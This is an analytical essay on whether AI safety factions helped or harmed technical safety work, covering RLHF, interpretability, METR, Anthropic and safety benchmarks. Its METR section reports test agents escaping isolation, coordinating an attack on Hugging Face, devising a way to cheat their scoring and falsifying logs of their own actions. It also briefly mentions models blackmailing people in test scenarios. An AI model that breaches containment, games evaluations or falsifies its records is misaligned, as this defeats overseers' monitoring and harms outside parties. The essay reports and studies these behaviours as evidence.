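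The administration's policy was also more moderate than its language. On September 21, *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026) described officials and executives competing to become Trump's new AI chief. But on September 29, about two weeks after his "hoax" posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. Its commitments are voluntary, so its value depends on whether the companies keep them. An executive order that day told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. In early October the proposed AI Force became the "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force and that its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary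 Scott Bessent.

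## Whether the factions helped or hurt technical safety work

Some technical safety work would exist without any of the factions, because companies want AI systems that follow instructions and academics studied robustness before effective altruists took an interest in AI. A faction helped if it sped up, improved or expanded that work, and hurt if it did the reverse. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a given faction, but this is easier to judge in some cases than in others.

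### Early money for alignment

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". American federal agencies also had little interest in it. Before about 2016, someone who wanted to study whether an advanced system would resist correction had few possible employers, and donors linked to effective altruism supported many of the people who tried.

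Companies would have paid for some technical safety work anyway. Several researchers at Google and OpenAI co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, and the paper uses the example of a cleaning robot to illustrate faults that would trouble any manufacturer. Companies had much less reason to pay for research on AI control, which starts from the assumption that a model may be working against its operator. A business selling chatbots in 2021 had no product that could do this, so donors probably brought the research forward by some years.

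Some of the early money produced little that researchers use today. Much of it went to mathematical theories of ideal agents, which Open Philanthropy later mostly stopped funding. The donors' influence was also greatest before ChatGPT's success in late 2022 gave companies commercial reasons to control how their models behaved.

### Learning from human feedback

The best-known product of early alignment research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on people's preferences. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated agent and asked which behavior they preferred. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained the agent to earn high reward from that model.

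The reward model gives each clip a score. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). With scores of 2 and 1, the chance is about 73%. If people keep choosing the second clip, training lowers the first score relative to the second. People need to judge only a small sample of the agent's behavior, because the reward model scores the rest.

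Academics had the basic idea first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it to TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions and the agent learned from a model of those scores, and to a similar method, COACH. The safety researchers added a reason to persist. Many of their colleagues thought human judgments were too expensive to train on, but Christiano wanted a first step towards supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, then built a team at OpenAI that applied the method to language models.

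Some people in AI safety regard the development of training with human feedback as the movement's worst mistake. They argue that it turned an awkward text predictor into ChatGPT, whose success started a commercial race. Defenders reply that training on examples of good answers works nearly as well, that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy to use, and that other companies would soon have adopted the method.

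Credit for the technique and blame for the race both depend on how quickly other companies would have adopted human feedback without the movement. If they would have adopted it just as quickly, the movement deserves little of either. The early history suggests that a few safety researchers did affect the timing. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, which also learned from human feedback, appeared two months before ChatGPT, and Irving, who had moved to DeepMind, helped lead that project too. The movement probably made both the safety benefits and the commercial benefits arrive earlier.

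### Interpretability and the cost of insularity

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work he and colleagues at OpenAI published from 2020. They looked for circuits, groups of connected components that carry out a recognizable step in a model's computation. Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer. Many researchers had come to distrust those maps. Several members of the group moved to Anthropic and in 2021 switched from studying image models to language models.

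The approach was new in research on images but much less so in research on language. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a community of academics who had analyzed the insides of language models since 2016 and whose workshop, founded in 2018, was immediately popular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that units in a small network could learn to represent understandable features. Sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activity into many features, only a few of them active at once, build on methods from the 1990s.

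Interpretability would therefore exist without AI safety, but it would probably be smaller. Saphra and Wiegreffe criticize the newer community, but they also credit it with making the field popular and note that effective altruist charities have given it millions of dollars. Companies' interpretability teams can also inspect leading models that academics cannot. By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters.

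It is less certain that the money went to the best methods. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers. Barez and colleagues, most of whom work in the field, still consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that matter most.

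The newcomers also repeated earlier work. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their research on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some argued against publishing because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. In activation patching, researchers copy part of a model's activity from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. One popular guide traced the technique to a 2022 paper, but two other groups had used it on neural networks in 2020.

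Ignoring earlier warnings can harm the science more than misplaced credit, which does little damage. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a piece of information from a larger model's activity. Before 2020, academics had found that badly designed probes could appear to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that many of the same criticisms apply to newer studies with probes. A researcher who does not know this history may think a model has learned something that only the probe has learned.

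Researchers who skip peer review have practical reasons. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Overworked conference reviewers also sometimes use a chatbot to review papers. But when Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, one reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. This is a poor reason, because people outside the group are most likely to know about earlier work or to doubt a shared assumption.

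Peer review alone would not have solved the problem. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave competing explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. Independent replication would help more, but it seems to be rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited a replication, outside audit or outside attack test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. One person coded all the papers, and with so small a sample, the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28%. Navaie did not check other AI papers in the same way, so the result does not show that alignment research is worse.

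Insularity may also have made researchers too ready to see what they feared. Transformer cites a paper that compares studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with studies of language in apes about 50 years earlier. In both cases, a close group of researchers interpreted ambiguous behavior as evidence of what they hoped or feared to find. The paper treats the risk as serious and calls for stronger evidence for that reason.

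### METR and the Hugging Face investigation

Much stronger evidence of misbehavior came from a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test that required agents to exploit known software flaws. The company meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They analyzed more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

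Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not be exploited. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they developed a universal way to cheat within four hours. But they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they reached the answer, so they spent days trying to fool it. They divided the work among themselves, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

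METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had first reported that they broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents that already have them and are looking for how they will be scored.

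METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned task. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. Even small falsifications are a warning sign, because developers rely on these records to monitor agents.

OpenAI's control over the investigation limits what outsiders can conclude from it. The company chose the dates METR could examine and could remove any non-public information, though METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents it describes as often unreliable. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in the future affected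 some decisions about the text.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for METR, but it invited the team back twice and provided fuller records after METR pointed out gaps.

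Without the safety movement, OpenAI could still have hired a security firm to trace the break-in, but few such firms would have known how to investigate why the agents cooperated or what they believed about their test. The British government's AI Security Institute has relevant skills, but METR's founders began testing advanced models before the institute opened.

The movement's main contribution to METR was probably people. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had earlier written a report for Open Philanthropy on when powerful AI might arrive, as Carlsmith mentions. METR's funding comes from more varied sources. Its first large institutional funding came from the Audacious Project, a donor collaboration housed at TED. METR said in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that it would use the money to assess whether AI systems could act as autonomous agents. Its other supporters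 include the Pew and Packard foundations, as well as funders closer to effective altruism.

METR has also become stricter about conflicts of interest. Barnes, METR's founder, once explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it would accept donations from some employees of AI companies if these made up less than half its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of the leading companies. Its independence has a drawback, since the high salaries at those companies, Barnes wrote, limit whom METR can hire.

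METR also developed the idea that a company should commit in advance to strengthening its safeguards when its models reach certain levels of capability. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within about eight months. These policies are voluntary and companies can revise them, but they gave capability testers a defined role in decisions about releasing models.

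### OpenAI, Anthropic and the race

The most serious charge against the safety movement is that people who feared advanced AI helped build it sooner. OpenAI's founders presented it in 2015 as a nonprofit alternative to companies such as Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. Dario Amodei and other OpenAI researchers then left and created another capable competitor, Anthropic, in 2021, partly because they thought a company should take safety more seriously.

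Donors' early grants to OpenAI probably did little to speed up its work, since Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant was small beside the $1 billion that Microsoft invested two years later. Their support for Anthropic mattered more, because few ordinary investors were eager at the time to fund a new laboratory with no product. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies supplied most of the $580 million that followed in 2022.

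Without this money, many of Anthropic's founders would probably have stayed at OpenAI, where several had worked on its largest language models, and OpenAI might have advanced faster with them. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and by 2021 it had an unreleased chatbot. Other companies would therefore have developed powerful models anyway, though it is less certain when they would have released them.

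The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic contributed to a race to release chatbots. It trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it. It began selling Claude only after ChatGPT came out, which is consistent with trying not to start a race. But OpenAI employees told The Atlantic in 2023 that a rumor about an Anthropic chatbot had helped persuade OpenAI's leaders to release ChatGPT quickly. If they were right, Anthropic increased the pressure on OpenAI even while holding back its own product.

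Defenders answer that someone would have built these systems anyway, and that a cautious company can do research that outsiders cannot. Anthropic's work on why safety training failed to carry over to agents needed its own leading models. Its early safeguards policy also gave competitors something to copy. Critics can reply that any company in a race can justify taking part this way, and that Anthropic now competes to release the most capable models.

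Both arguments could be right, because Anthropic may have improved safety research while also shortening the time available for it. The net effect depends on how much sooner dangerous systems arrive because of Anthropic and how much safer it makes them, but nobody has a good estimate of either.

### The OpenAI board crisis

In November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. OpenAI's unusual structure gave its nonprofit board this power so that the board could put the public's interests ahead of investors'. Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had clear ties to effective altruism. The others were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran another technology company.

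The directors gave employees almost no explanation for removing Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and many of them stood to lose money if a planned sale of shares collapsed. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The episode showed that a board may be unable to use its legal power to remove a chief executive if employees and investors object.

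The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 damaged effective altruism's reputation for competence. Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud had already led people to doubt the movement's honesty a year earlier. The evidence that the attempt harmed technical research is weaker. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its available computing power to a new team on aligning superintelligent systems. The team broke up in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he also described long-standing disagreements with the company's leadership. He then led alignment research at Anthropic, so some of the work continued there.

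The directors' defenders say the directors were doing their job and that later accounts of Altman's conduct supported them. A law firm's review, commissioned by OpenAI, found that the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. Effective altruists also did not have enough votes to dismiss him on their own. The movement bears some responsibility for how badly its members handled the dismissal, but the dispute would probably have arisen without them.

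### Safety tests that track capability

A different kind of harm occurs when researchers mistake a more capable model for a safer one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests how often safety benchmarks could cause this mistake. It scores each model's capability using 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score weights the test results to separate the models as much as possible, and it captures about 71% of the variation in results among 26 chat models.

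They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings were identical, 0% means they were unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to score worse on the safety benchmark.

| Subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answers | MT-Bench | 79% |
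| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 78% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 89% |
| Bias in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 29% |
| Harmful choices in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −67% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at about 68% on average, so the first five benchmarks behaved like more capability tests. A company could train a larger model, score higher on them and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The problem affected scalable oversight, which they note was popular with effective altruist researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind but had attracted little interest elsewhere.

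Most of the bias tests measured something other than capability, but companies could still misuse the ones that did measure it. The bias benchmark BBQ included questions with clear answers only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that tested for bias. Scores on the clear questions had a 77% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. Researchers in scalable oversight use GPQA's difficult science questions to test whether a non-expert can reach the right answer with an AI system's help. That experiment can be informative even if stronger models answer more of the questions themselves. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. The score is useful for comparing methods on one model but misleading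 for comparing different models, because it mostly rewards accuracy.

Most of the *Safetywashing* researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, so this criticism came from within the field. The models they tested are now far out of date, but others have continued the work. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites the study as the closest precedent for its own audit of claims about AI capabilities. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined tests for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025.

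In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' behavior as safe or unsafe. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would be right that often and catch every unsafe record. It would score 0.69 on the test's main measure. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, even though they could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

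Wang and colleagues also found that the link between safety scores and capability depended on how they scored the same answers. The correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 when they weighted safe and unsafe records equally, but 0.16 when they counted how many safe records a model recognized. Three tests of agents' safety ranked the same 18 models differently, so no single score could represent safety in general. In separate fictional scenarios, models that scored higher on knowledge tended to blackmail people or leak information more often.

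Poor benchmarks are common throughout AI research, so the movement probably did not cause the problem. But it made mistakes more harmful by encouraging companies and governments to rely on safety tests.

### What the other factions contributed

AI ethics has produced one of the clearest results of any faction. In 2018 Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test on the three programs that Buolamwini and Gebru had audited and on two from other companies.

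| Company | In the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The two new companies, Amazon and Kairos, give some idea of what might have happened without the audit. All three audited companies did better than both of them, which suggests that public criticism helped. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had measured the new companies' programs earlier, and the audited companies knew what kind of test to expect. Still, few claims about AI safety funding have even this good a comparison group.

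The record on documentation is more mixed. AI ethics researchers persuaded many companies to adopt model cards but could not ensure that companies disclosed more in them. *Frontier Lag* reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much companies reveal about their models, fell from 58 to 40 over two editions. Part of the fall may come from stricter grading, because the index's criteria changed between editions.

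The e/acc movement probably affected safety research more by opposing regulation than by promoting open models. Its supporters can claim that open models help safety research, and Ren and colleagues' study depended heavily on them, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. But Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, before e/acc had much influence, and other companies had their own commercial reasons to follow. On regulation, e/acc joined the broad campaign against SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, and may have contributed to a year's delay before the state passed a narrower law.

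There is even less evidence about d/acc's effect. The most direct result of d/acc is Entrepreneur First's program for defensive startups. Many d/acc supporters were working on their technologies before the term existed, and no study has compared their output with that of similar researchers outside d/acc.

### The movement and its label

Effective altruism affects research through grants, training and hiring. Its label also has an effect when people judge work by the name, whether or not the movement was involved. In 2026, Trump administration officials began the attacks that Forlini describes, even as safety funding from donors linked to the movement was growing faster than ever.

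So far the label seems to have done little damage to technical work. The American and British governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names but kept testing models for dangerous capabilities, and donors did not withdraw. Less visible harm is harder to rule out. Saphra told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of the safety community as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Some good researchers may have stayed away for that reason, and a survey of people already in the field would not include them.

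A label can also attract people to research. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe academics who began to call their work "mechanistic", although their methods had hardly changed, because students and funders were looking for that word. The term began as a technical distinction, but one of its meanings had become simply research by people from a particular community.

### Which cases have the strongest evidence

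The ranking below reflects how well the evidence shows that a faction changed technical work, not how large or important the change was.

| Rank | Case | Effect | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public audits by AI ethics researchers | Helped | Strong | No earlier results for the comparison companies |
| 2 | Early funding for alignment | Helped | Fairly strong | Companies might have started soon afterwards |
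| 3 | Independent evaluators such as METR | Helped | Fairly strong | Governments might have filled the gap |
| 4 | Growth of interpretability | Mostly helped | Moderate | The money may have favored the wrong methods |
| 5 | Insular research habits | Hurt | Moderate | Nobody has measured the wasted effort |
| 6 | Learning from human feedback | Both | Moderate | Others might have adopted it as quickly |
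| 7 | OpenAI, Anthropic and the race | Disputed | Weak | The founders would have built AI elsewhere |
| 8 | The OpenAI board crisis | Probably hurt | Weak | The safety team had older disputes with management |
| 9 | Safety tests that track capability | Hurt | Weak | Other AI research has the same problem |
| 10 | e/acc and d/acc | Unclear | Weak | Most of the work predates the names |

*Safetywashing* ranks low despite its good measurements because they show a fault in the tests but don't show that a faction caused it. The race ranks only seventh, yet it could outweigh everything above it. If Anthropic's founding brought dangerous systems forward by even a year, researchers have a year less to make them safe, and better interpretability or a few good investigations might not make up for that. If it didn't change the timing, the safety movement's record on technical work is clearly positive.
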